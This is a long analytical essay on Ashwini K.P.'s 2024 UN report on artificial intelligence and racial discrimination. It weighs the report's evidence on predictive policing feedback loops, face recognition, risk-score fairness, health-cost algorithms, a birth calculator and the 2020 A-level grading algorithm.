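# Ashwini K.P.'s 2024 report to the UN Human Rights Council on artificial intelligence and racial discrimination

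## From the 2020 report on digital technology to the June 2024 report on AI

Ashwini K.P.'s *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2024) is a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council on artificial intelligence (AI) and racial discrimination. Its central claim is that a widespread belief that technology is neutral allows AI to perpetuate racial discrimination, while governments regulate too slowly and with too little attention to race.

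The Human Rights Council is a UN body of 47 states that meets in Geneva to promote and protect human rights. It appoints outside experts, many of them called Special Rapporteurs, to follow particular subjects or countries. Nolan, Leibl and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures*, explain that these experts are not UN staff and receive no pay. Both conditions underline their independence, and also mean that they often have another job. The experts write to governments about alleged violations, visit countries and give the Council a report every year. They have no enforcement power, and Nolan and colleagues attribute any influence they have to expertise, visibility and public pressure.

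The 2024 report is not legally binding, but the treaty behind much of its argument binds every state that has joined it. When Ashwini K.P. writes that states must act against racial discrimination, she is mostly restating a duty they have already accepted. Her view of how far that duty applies to software design is an interpretation, and governments may dispute it.

Ashwini K.P. is the sixth person to hold the racism mandate. The Council appointed her in October 2022 and she started on 1 November, according to a biographical note from OHCHR, the UN's human rights office. Stanford APARC's *Global Perspective of Caste and Race Within UN Mechanisms* records that she taught political science at St. Joseph's College in India. Her research concerns social exclusion, particularly discrimination by descent and occupation in South Asia. The UN Human Rights Council's *Item 9* (2026), the programme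 for its July 2026 session, lists her as still in post after a resolution extended the mandate for three years. Northeastern Law's *Special procedures* gives six years as the maximum any such expert may serve.

### What counts as racial discrimination

The treaty is the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (the Convention), the UN's main treaty on the subject. Under its first article, excluding, restricting, favouring or otherwise distinguishing between people on grounds of race, colour, descent, ethnicity or nationality of origin is racial discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing their equal enjoyment of human rights in any field of public life. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination*, a legal note on the treaty, reproduces the wording.

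Discrimination need not be intentional under the Convention, which defines it by "purpose or effect". *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (Achiume, 2020), the report on which Ashwini K.P. builds, gives an example from Paraguay. The country introduced a digital employment system that let employers sort and filter jobseekers, but offered it only in Spanish, which fewer than half of its rural indigenous people speak. The system may have had no discriminatory purpose, but it restricted access to work along ethnic lines, and that effect is enough under the Convention. Ashwini K.P. applies the same reasoning to AI, so a state has a duty to act whether a system discriminates by design or by accident.

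Under this test, not every statistical difference between groups is a violation. In *General recommendation XIV on article 1, paragraph 1, of the Convention* (1993), CERD, the committee of experts that monitors the Convention, explained that it judges effects by looking for an unjustifiable disparate impact on a group. A gap in outcomes prompts the inquiry, and the state may then try to justify it. Showing an effect on a racial group requires disaggregated data, meaning statistics broken down by race or ethnicity. Achiume observed that many states fail to collect such data and that some European Union countries prohibit its collection, and she urged those countries to change their rules.

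### The 2020 argument against technical fixes

E. Tendayi Achiume, a legal scholar now at Stanford, held the mandate until late 2022 and was the first woman in the post, which dates from 1993, according to the UCLA Law Promise Institute's *Former UN Special Rapporteur on Racism*. Her 2020 report covers "emerging digital technologies" in general but focuses on systems that make predictions or decisions.

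Achiume starts from the claim that technology is "never neutral". It reflects the values and interests of the people who influence its design and use, and it is shaped by the same inequalities as the rest of society. She describes several ways this happens. A handful of companies, most of them in Silicon Valley, build systems that people use in very different societies. Their staff, especially at the top, come from a narrow range of backgrounds. The companies also seek profit. Even if a company has no racist aim, she argues, where race is already linked to wealth and opportunity, the profitable product will typically fit the existing pattern and often reinforce it.

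Achiume then discusses what she calls the colour-blind approach, which means treating everyone the same and avoiding any explicit analysis of race, even where history has left groups in different positions. She objects that a system can sort people by race even without race as an input, because other inputs carry the same information. One of her examples is a tool from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment. It used personal details, including ethnicity, and the patient's earlier missed appointments. If the developer deleted ethnicity, the tool would still use earlier absences, which probably reflect whether a patient could pay for transport or childcare or take time off work. All of these correlate with income, and through income with race. Achiume also cites a study in which Black patients were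 more likely to receive overbooked slots, and so waited longer when they turned up.

A colour-blind rule can also do harm. Recruitment software that is barred from considering ethnicity can undercut the special measures a state has adopted to widen access to jobs.

Third, Achiume argues that one of the biggest obstacles to addressing discrimination is the habit of treating it as a task for computer scientists, who will solve it "by engineering bias-free data and algorithms". She sees the problem as fundamentally political, social and economic, and writes that more perfect modelling will not "cure" inequality. In her view, people miss this because they believe that technology shapes society without being shaped by it, and that technology can solve social problems in general. She therefore wants experts on the politics and economics of racism to be involved at every stage of research and decision-making,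 and affected communities to hold decision-making roles.

These pages contain either report's fullest critique of technical fixes, meaning changes to data, models or software that are meant to remove bias without addressing how people use the system or whether they should use it at all. Achiume argues that engineering is not enough, but she does not dismiss it. She says there remains a great need to scrutinise its quality, and the bans she supports would last until someone has sufficiently mitigated the risk, which presupposes that mitigation is sometimes possible.

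An engineer could accept all of this and still reply that a given system can be repaired, since a bias that society produced might be removed from a particular piece of software without social reform. Some of her own evidence supports that reply. To illustrate that technology is never neutral, she cites a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of which misidentified Black and East Asian faces far more often than white ones. Engineers can measure that kind of error gap and work to narrow it, but doing so would not settle whose faces the police should be searching for. Her argument therefore leaves open how much of each system's harm comes from errors and how much from its use, which is an empirical question.

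Even the Council's own experts disagree about Achiume's premise that technology is not neutral. The UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent, in a report that followed a consultation in July 2024, described digitalization, AI and other new technologies as "inherently neutral". This disagreement could affect regulation, because someone who thinks technology is neutral has reason to regulate mainly how people use it, whereas on Achiume's view design choices need scrutiny too.

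### What the 2024 report adds

Ashwini K.P. quotes her predecessor's passage on neutrality at length and repeats the call to reject colour-blind regulation. Her argument against technical fixes is shorter than her predecessor's, but sharper in three places.

She writes that an algorithm can produce biased outcomes even when the data are "perfectly representative", because bias can enter through the choices of the people who design it. Achiume had already described such choices, but the 2024 wording rules out the most popular remedy, which is to collect more data about the missing groups and consider the matter dealt with. She also writes that AI is "not a panacea" for the problems of society, using a word that Achiume had applied to international human rights law in 2020. And she criticises a race to integrate AI into society "without due consideration of whether it is necessary". That means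 asking whether a school or police force needs a system at all before discussing how to repair it. This is arguably her most useful addition, but unfortunately her list of recommendations to states contains no separate item on it.

In the paragraph that contains the last two points, Ashwini correctly recalls that Achiume called on states to reject a colour-blind approach. A few lines later, she refers to "prior calls for a 'colour-blind' approach". The argument requires "against" instead of "for", so quoting that sentence alone would reverse both women's position.

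### How the report was made

Ashwini K.P. chose the subject as part of a wider focus on digital technology and racism. Her office invited governments, civil society groups, international organisations and national human rights institutions to send material by 31 March 2024. According to Media Rights Agenda's *OHCHR Calls for Inputs on the Relationship Between AI and Racial Discrimination*, the office wanted examples of AI's effects in fields such as policing, schools, health care and border control. It also asked about national laws and measures to make companies respect human rights. The report is dated 3 June 2024, and she presented it to the Council on 8 July, according to ISHR's *HRC56*.

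Her footnotes cite official responses from Brazil, Spain, the European Union and Australia's national human rights institution, the Australian Human Rights Commission. The Commission's *AI and Racial Discrimination* (2024) has a section on a moratorium. Most of the other responses came from civil society, including InternetLab, AI for the People, The London Story and a group of Brazilian experts. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform report on AI and racial discrimination* sets out what the organisation wanted covered, including when human rights concerns should lead to a ban on an AI application. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and, at Stanford Law School, a human rights clinic and the Center for Racial Justice helped with research and analysis.

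The report is a synthesis of existing sources. Ashwini K.P. reports no measurements of her own, and she uses the word "reportedly" throughout. Her sources range from peer-reviewed studies to newspaper stories, campaign reports and a 2017 article on the blogging site Medium. Some statements have little support. The sentence on governments that use AI to profile people by ethnicity and the list of steps that Australia, China, India and Japan have taken to regulate AI both rest on a single submission from the organisation NetMission.Asia. These statements may still be correct, but the reliability of each of her examples depends on its source.

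### Four causes

Ashwini K.P. groups the ways AI contributes to racial discrimination under four headings. She presents them as parts of systemic racism, by which she means laws, policies, practices and attitudes that together produce discrimination, whether or not anyone intends it.

A system that learns from examples does worse on groups missing from those examples, and it learns any prejudice in the past decisions it is trained on. Ashwini K.P. gives the example of American police photograph databases. Facial recognition software makes more errors on people of African descent, and the databases hold a disproportionate number of their photographs, which compounds the risk of a false match. Biased decisions also create new records, which then inform later decisions. She counts privacy among the data problems too, for instance when data from a health app reach the police without the patient's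 consent. Developers can fix some of these problems by adding missing faces or correcting faulty labels, but this doesn't obtain the patient's consent or undo the policing that filled the databases.

Design problems arise from choices about what a system should predict, which variables it uses, and what counts as success. If a lender's software uses credit scores as a proxy (a stand-in) for the risk of a loan, it will disadvantage groups whose scores are lower because of earlier exclusion. Technical fixes can help most with this kind of problem, since a developer can replace the proxy with a better measure. But somebody must first compare the results by race and notice the problem, which a developer who takes a colour-blind approach to race will not do.

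AI can be used to discriminate deliberately. Police forces have reportedly used it to watch and overpolice particular communities, and political actors can use it to produce disinformation along racial lines. Achiume had given a starker example, citing reports that China combined cameras with facial recognition to look exclusively for Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and to record their movements. Technical fixes don't help in such cases, because software that recognised Uighur faces more accurately would make the surveillance more effective.

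Accountability is lacking because many systems are "black boxes", whose users cannot tell how they reached a result, and because contract and intellectual property law often keeps outsiders from examining them. Someone denied a loan by such a system may never learn which factor counted against her, and so has little evidence to take to court. Better record-keeping and tools that explain a model's output could help somewhat, but they would not end trade secrecy or give people somewhere to appeal.

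Under this last heading, Ashwini K.P. writes that algorithms, once exposed to data, are "constantly updating themselves", so that people who rely on them may lose track of the criteria in use. This is true of some systems, such as a video service that adjusts its recommendations as viewers click, but not of many others. Often the developer trains a model, freezes its parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) and keeps that version in use until a new one replaces it. The large language models behind chatbots normally operate this way, even when the chatbot keeps notes about a user.

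The distinction matters because a fixed model is in one respect easier to examine than a human official. An auditor with access can run thousands of invented applicants through it, changing one detail at a time, and compare the results. Some complaints also don't require seeing inside the model. A claimant who has to prove intent needs to know the reason for a decision, and may fail if the model is a black box. But under the Convention's effect test, data on outcomes by race can provide much of the evidence, if someone has collected it.

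## Policing and criminal justice: the evidence in 2024 and what has been found since

Ashwini K.P. takes her longest set of examples from law enforcement, and the evidence behind them is uneven. Researchers have modelled predictive policing in detail and tested it in the field, but some of her figures on face recognition don't support the claims she bases on them.

### How predictive policing can feed on its own records

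Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will occur or who will commit them. Place-based systems use the time, location and type of past crimes to mark areas for patrol. Person-based systems rate individuals, using details such as age, criminal record and history of drug use. Ashwini K.P. objects to both for similar reasons. Police have long paid more attention to some racial groups, so those groups appear more often in the records used to train the software. Location or education can also act as a proxy for race.

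Place-based systems also have a feedback problem. Officers patrol the areas the software flags and record new offences there, which leads the software to flag the same areas again. According to Ashwini K.P., this generates "increasingly biased predictions". Whether the bias increases depends on how the police use the predictions to assign patrols.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, but police have so far recorded 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B. Patrols detect a total of 20 offences a month, in proportion to the time they spend in each district.

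| How the police use the records | Records after a year (A and B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Every patrol goes to the district with the larger record | 300 and 40 | 88% |
| Patrols split in proportion to the records | 204 and 136 | 60% |
| Same split, but analysts divide each district's detections by its share of patrols | 300 and 280 | 52% |

Under the first rule, A receives all 240 new detections and B looks almost free of crime. Under the second, A gains 12 detections a month and B gains 8, so the old bias persists but does not grow. The correction in the last row divides A's 12 by 0.6 and B's 8 by 0.4, which gives 20 for each. The districts then look equal in the new data, and the original gap of 20 matters less every month.

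Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved a more general version in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They represent the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. The police draw a ball to choose a district, put it back, and add another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends only on the starting balls and on chance, so the police never learn that the districts are alike. If the urn starts with 60 balls for district A and 40 for the other, A's final share will usually be between 50% and 70%.

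That stability disappears once crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol. The proof doesn't establish how quickly this happens. In the example above, if B had 110 offences a month to A's 100, B's record would take more than 25 years just to catch up with A's. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more. When Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in two districts of Oakland, California, the model eventually sent every patrol to one district, though it had only 57% of the two districts' estimated drug offences.

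The remedy proposed by Ensign and colleagues resembles the last row of the table. Police could apply it without access to the software's code, since it changes only the input data. It works, at least in the model, but it assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against that assumption and accept that their remedy might fail without it. The remedy also wouldn't help if officers stopped Black residents more readily than white residents of the same district.

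The best-known evidence for the loop comes from *To predict and serve?* (2016) by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Ashwini K.P. cites. They ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, on Oakland's drug-crime records. Two areas with mostly poor, non-white residents had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. Guided by the algorithm, police would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people.

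This result shows software reproducing an existing bias. To study whether the bias would grow, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols raised recorded crime in the targeted places by 20%, and found that the algorithm gave a steadily higher probability that crime was concentrated there. The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, pointed out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force.

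A common objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language. Still, drug offences seem especially likely to produce the feedback loop, because a drug sale mostly enters the records when an officer sees it, whereas a burglary usually has a victim who calls the police.

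### Tests on real streets

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) used a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of twenty boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

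The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when analysts did. About twice as many arrests occurred in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts', but more crime occurred there too, and arrests per crime were no higher.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts did. It doesn't show that either was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues say, because the analysts' choices may already have reflected biased policing. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The maps alternated from day to day, so a bias that built up in shared crime records could have affected both, which made the trial poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The Markup attributes the study to PredPol's founders, who had an obvious interest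 in the result.

Using victims' reports instead of arrests does not entirely remove the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and colleagues on Bogotá, where victims in some districts report fewer of the crimes they suffer. Models trained on those reports marked too few hot spots in those districts. This bias could also treat people unequally, by depriving them of protection.

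Later field evidence is less reassuring than the Los Angeles trial. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 its police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to make the predictions. The software kept calculating patrol boxes from the old set of crimes but did not show them to officers. This gave Jabri a set of places with similar predicted risk that officers had not been told to patrol.

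Patrolling the boxes reduced serious property and violent crime by about three offences per 1,000 boxes. It also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence and for traffic incidents. The gap for violence widened because police arrested fewer white people, while Jabri found suggestive evidence that they arrested more Black people for traffic incidents. This fits a study commissioned by the British government and cited by Ashwini K.P., which found that labelling a place a "hotspot" could prime officers to expect crime and to stop people because of bias.

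Jabri's results also complicate the feedback loop, because its direction depends on which crimes the software counts. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries are recorded and the software becomes less likely to send officers back. It becomes more likely to do so if patrols uncover offences that would otherwise go unrecorded. The software in this jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents as inputs, so the additional traffic arrests were a harm in themselves but would not have affected its predictions.

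The most recent studies have mixed results. Han and Oh (2025), in *AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments*, followed 3,270 municipal departments from 2016 to 2022. Departments that adopted analytical tools, including predictive policing, made 9.1% fewer arrests, and the Black share of arrests fell by 3.1%, while the rate at which they solved crimes did not fall. The tools were not randomly assigned, and departments that adopted them may have been making other reforms at the same time. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the general claim that such software makes policing more racially skewed.

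Semsar and colleagues simulated policing in Baltimore to compare predictive systems with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police use simpler statistics to find high-crime areas. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive systems were on average fairer and more accurate, but their bias grew faster, so a longer run might reverse the ranking. In some versions, the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods. A simulation can't show what Baltimore's officers did, but this one suggests that a finding from Oakland may not apply to another city.

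The benefits matter too, because under the Convention a state may try to justify a disparate impact. At average patrol levels in Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. *What Works in American Policing*, a review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that a randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. A police force would struggle to defend a racial disparity with gains this uncertain. Even so, Amnesty International UK, which campaigns against such tools, found them in almost three-quarters of British forces.

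These studies support a narrower claim than Ashwini K.P.'s. Feedback loops are a real risk under some patrol rules and for some crimes. None of the field studies has shown predictions growing steadily more biased over years of use, and the clearest harm, in Jabri's data, comes from what happens once police treat a place as high-risk.

### The suspect plan in New South Wales

Ashwini K.P.'s example of person-based prediction is the New South Wales police's suspect-targeting plan in Australia. Citing the Australian Human Rights Commission's submission, she describes the plan as "algorithm-based" and writes that it reportedly led to a disproportionately high number of police interactions with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people before it ended. The disproportion is well documented, but the algorithm probably played only a small part in it.

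*An investigation into the use of the NSW Police Force Suspect Targeting Management Plan* (Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, 2023) is the state police watchdog's five-year study of the plan's use on people under 18. Police had run the plan since 2000. Local commands chose people they suspected of repeated offending, and officers then watched them, stopped and searched them, and visited their homes.

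The third version of the plan, in November 2020, introduced a score called the Crime Severity Index. Each offence is worth 185 points minus its place in a national ranking of seriousness, so murder, ranked first, is worth 184. The software adds up the points for a person's charges over six months and includes other police records at a lower weight. Charges that a court later dismissed still counted, and one incident could count more than once.

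Officers did not have to follow the score. The software listed people with more than 400 points, but commands could choose others. Of 128 young people whose files showed a score, 38 scored below 400 and five scored zero. One young person's file gave the reason as "Believes is committing crime", without naming a crime. The police told the watchdog that the index was neither a risk assessment nor a form of crime modelling.

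By 2022, 71% of the young people on the plan identified as Aboriginal, according to *Ending the unfair and unlawful STMP*, a page from the Justice and Equity Centre, a legal organisation that opposed the plan. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission called the over-representation "gross". It had already asked the police to reduce it after reviewing young people targeted between 2016 and 2018, before the index existed. The score therefore can't have created the over-representation, though it may have helped to sustain it and made it look objective.

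The case supports Ashwini K.P.'s wider argument better than it supports her description. The police revised the plan after the first review, partly to standardise how officers chose targets, but the watchdog found that little had changed. In May 2023 it told them it had no confidence that further training or policy changes would solve the problem. Police stopped applying the plan to under-18s that October. Her statement that the plan had ended was slightly premature. In a letter, *STMP III discontinuance* (2025), the NSW Police Force told the watchdog that its leadership did not decide to close the last part, which covered domestic violence, until 24 March 2025.

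### Automated identification, from street cameras to weapons

Face recognition software compares an image, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of known faces. The software has a higher error rate on Black faces, and Black people are overrepresented in police databases, so the two effects multiply. If the software wrongly matches one group's faces twice as often per comparison as another's, and police hold three times as many photographs of that group relative to its size, its members are about six times as likely to be wrongly matched.

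Part of Ashwini K.P.'s evidence is a study of software that classifies faces by gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. The 2019 review of 189 algorithms that Achiume used is more relevant because it tested identification.

Her most striking figure is that 90% of people arrested in Brazilian cities on the basis of face recognition were of African descent. She takes it from a group of Brazilian experts and attributes it to a 2019 study. She gives neither the number of arrests nor the racial make-up of the population, and the percentage means little without them. It would be a modest excess in a city where 80% of residents are Black, but a large one where half are. The figure also counts correct and false matches together. It could reflect faulty software, cameras placed in Black neighbourhoods, or a wanted list that was already skewed, and each would need a different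 remedy.

The Indian example is weaker. Citing an Amnesty International campaign page, Ashwini K.P. writes that the Delhi police's system was reportedly accurate in only 2% of cases and put minority communities at disproportionate risk of false arrest. The police gave the 2% figure to a court in 2018, in a case about missing children. A system that rarely finds a missing child may simply return no match, which would not lead to a false arrest. A single overall figure also can't show that minorities fare worse than anyone else. India objected in July 2024 that the passage was misleading, and it had a point about this figure. Showing that the system is accurate or fair would still require a test of false matches broken down by group.

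In 2019 police in New Jersey reportedly arrested a Black man after a false match by software and held him for ten days. He faced up to 25 years in prison, and prosecutors kept the case open for almost a year despite evidence that cleared him.

Han and Oh also found that the effect of surveillance tools depended on the police department. The tools, which in their study include face recognition and number-plate readers, increased racial disparities in arrests by 7.6% in departments where more than 83% of officers were white, but had no such effect in diverse departments.

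ShotSpotter, an American gunshot detection system, uses microphones to locate sounds that might be gunfire and sends the audio to a person for review. Ashwini K.P. reports that police install such systems disproportionately in neighbourhoods of racially marginalised groups, and that error rates can be very high. In Chicago in February 2024, officers answering a false alert reportedly opened fire on a child who was lighting fireworks. The microphones don't detect race, but if police install them only in some neighbourhoods, false alerts will send armed officers expecting a gunman only to those neighbourhoods.

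She extends the argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and warns that their target profiles may include race or reflect their programmers' biases. Her main example is Israel's reported use of Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, though these systems propose targets and are not themselves weapons. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

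### Risk scores and two meanings of fairness

Courts in some countries use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and judges may consult the score when they decide on bail, sentence or parole. Ashwini K.P. warns that an algorithm designed to minimise new offences might recommend longer sentences, because people in prison cannot commit crimes in the community. Her warning about badly chosen goals is sensible, but she gives no example of a court tool that did this.

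Her main evidence is a 2016 American study by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, mislabelled Black people as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people. The developer replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both could be right, because they were measuring different things.

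In a hypothetical example, the tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In the first group, 500 will reoffend, and in the second, 300 will. In both groups, the tool misses 40% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

In the first group, the tool correctly flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. They make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. The group has 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In the second group, the tool flags 300 people, 180 of them correctly and 120 wrongly. This group has 700 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120 out of 700, or 17%.

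The general relation is

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate),

where p is the share of the group that reoffends and precision is the share of flagged people who do. If p differs between groups, an imperfect tool that flags anyone correctly cannot have equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false positive rates all at once. More representative training data would not change this. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 17% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%.

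Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most. A judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant will care about precision, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. A gap in that rate between racial groups is the kind of unequal effect that should prompt a state to justify the tool under the Convention.

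The calculation also takes the reoffending rates as given, but researchers often count a new arrest as a new offence. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, its members are more likely to be caught for the same conduct, and its measured rate rises. A tool could then have equal measured precision across groups while overstating the danger that this group poses.

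## Health care, education and generative AI: the evidence in 2024 and what has been found since

### Spending as a proxy for illness

Ashwini K.P. describes health care algorithms that use patients' past costs to decide who should get extra care. Past spending has proved a poor measure of illness. She cites no source, but her example matches a well-known American case. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems used to find patients with complex needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the sample as 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital.

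The tool predicted each patient's health costs and used the prediction as a risk score. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Among people with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

Suppose two women each have four chronic conditions. One sees her doctors regularly and her care costs $8,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and her care costs $5,000. Ranking patients for extra help by predicted spending would put the first woman ahead even if the forecast were perfect, although both are equally ill. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the tool predicted costs equally well for both racial groups, so checking its accuracy by race would not have exposed the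 problem.

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer's team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off for extra help with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86%, while the trade news site Healthcare Dive puts the reduction at 84%. NIHCM, an American health policy foundation, explains that bias here means how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than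 White patients with the same score.

This is about as good as a technical fix gets, though a simulation can't show how many more Black patients hospitals went on to enrol. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's own check partly answers that objection, at least for this product. The new target is still limited because no one can record a chronic condition until the patient sees a doctor, and better prediction does not improve access to doctors.

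### Taking race out of a birth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between another one and an attempt at vaginal birth. In 2007 an American research network published a calculator that estimated her chance of a successful vaginal birth from her age, body mass index, birth history, the reason for the earlier caesarean, and her race or ethnicity. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* describes how the calculator lowered its estimates for Black and Hispanic women.

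The deduction mattered because clinicians had a reason to treat 60% as a threshold. According to *Automating Racism*, women who attempted a vaginal birth with a score below 60% had twice the complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean. If the deduction lowered a woman's score from 65% to 55%, her race alone could change the advice she got. Ashwini K.P. writes that the calculator "potentially" worsened disparities by discouraging clinicians from offering vaginal birth, and her caution seems right.

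That discouragement may have been harmful. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latina women had higher rates of severe complications with planned caesareans than with vaginal births, while White women's rates were similar for both. The comparison makes trying for a vaginal birth look somewhat safer than it is, because women who try and then need an unplanned caesarean are counted in a separate group with a higher risk. A good forecast of whether an attempt will succeed is therefore useful, and removing race would be of doubtful benefit if it made the forecast much worse. Somewhat reassuringly, *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* cites an adaptation used outside the United States that left race out and found it insignificant.

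A version without race or ethnicity replaced the calculator in 2021. In 2022, NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system with about 25,000 births a year, launched a programme that surveyed its clinicians on whether they had heard of the change. The new version's effect on births is hard to isolate because the US rate of vaginal birth after caesarean was already rising. *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (Chehab, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) cites an increase from 10.7% in 2010 to 16.2% in 2020.

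*Automating Racism* points out that the new calculator also treats every earlier caesarean as clinically necessary. A caesarean performed without good reason could therefore still count against a woman at her next birth. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Cesarean Birth Trends in the United States* found that the racial gap in first caesareans had widened by 2021, which changes to a calculator for second births cannot affect.

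### Missing images and misread oxygen levels

For skin cancer, Ashwini K.P. relies on a survey of 21 open-access image collections with more than 100,000 pictures, in which darker skin was significantly underrepresented. She adds that researchers have suggested detection software performs worse on darker skin. The survey makes this likely, but it measured what the collections contained, not any product's errors. Developers may have trained their software on private images instead, so finding out how many cancers a particular tool misses requires testing it on patients with different skin tones.

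Her remaining health example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these devices overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin, which could make patients look less ill than they were. The error is serious, but it comes from how the device measures light and is calibrated, and an ordinary oximeter does not need machine learning.

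### School grades without examinations

The United Kingdom cancelled its A-level examinations, which largely determine university entry, during the pandemic in 2020. Teachers predicted their students' results instead. The national regulator then used an algorithm to adjust the predictions to fit each school's past grades. This limited grade inflation, but a strong student could lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly.

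The algorithm downgraded 40% of students, many of them at schools in poorer areas, and upgraded a disproportionate number at fee-paying schools. The government reversed the adjustments after a public outcry, but they had already disrupted university admissions.

Ashwini K.P. rightly calls this a cautionary example, but her figures cover income and school type, not race. Ethnicity correlates with both, so a racial effect is plausible. To establish one, she would have needed to compare the adjustments by ethnic group, ideally among students with the same predicted grades. The government withdrew the system rather than fixing it, and went back to teachers' judgement, which may have its own biases.

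Her other education examples raise the question of whether schools need these tools. Predictive tools in countries such as Finland and the United States estimate students' future success, and she writes that they often rate racial minorities lower, which may lead teachers to steer them away from ambitious choices. Some schools in Brazil use face recognition to take attendance, reportedly without first studying the risk of discrimination. Teachers could read out names instead. In a case from the Netherlands, students of African descent had to shine lights on their faces before examination software would recognise them, a problem that better software might fix.

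### How much of this is AI?

Ashwini K.P. presents her examples as "clear evidence" that AI is already contributing to racial discrimination. She defines predictive AI broadly, as models that use historical data and patterns to forecast outcomes. The birth calculator fits that definition, although it is a fixed formula with a few inputs. The A-level algorithm was a statistical adjustment. The oximeter fits only if the definition covers almost any device that turns a signal into a number.

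Whether a tool is called AI makes no difference to the people affected. The Convention's test concerns effects, and a formula can deny someone care just as a neural network can. The distinction does matter for the claim about AI, because these three cases show only that numerical rules can build in racial disadvantage, which was true long before machine learning. They give little support to the idea that recent AI has made the problem worse.

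They may also make racial bias look easier to fix than it is. The birth calculator listed race as an input, so critics could see it and the designers could remove it. A large language model has no such input to remove, and it can infer race from a name, a college or a turn of phrase.

### What the 2024 report says about generative AI

Ashwini K.P. discusses generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, only briefly. She says it will bring many new uses and human rights questions. Besides racial disinformation, she discusses language models' weaker performance outside English, which could disadvantage some students. She also says that software for detecting AI-written student work "may contain algorithmic bias", and that the harm would be worse where a school has no fair appeals process.

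The research Ashwini K.P. cites on languages dates from 2019 to 2023, so it describes models several generations old. Because language is not the same as race, any racial effect depends on who speaks the languages that a model handles badly. She words her point about detectors conditionally and gives no error rates by group.

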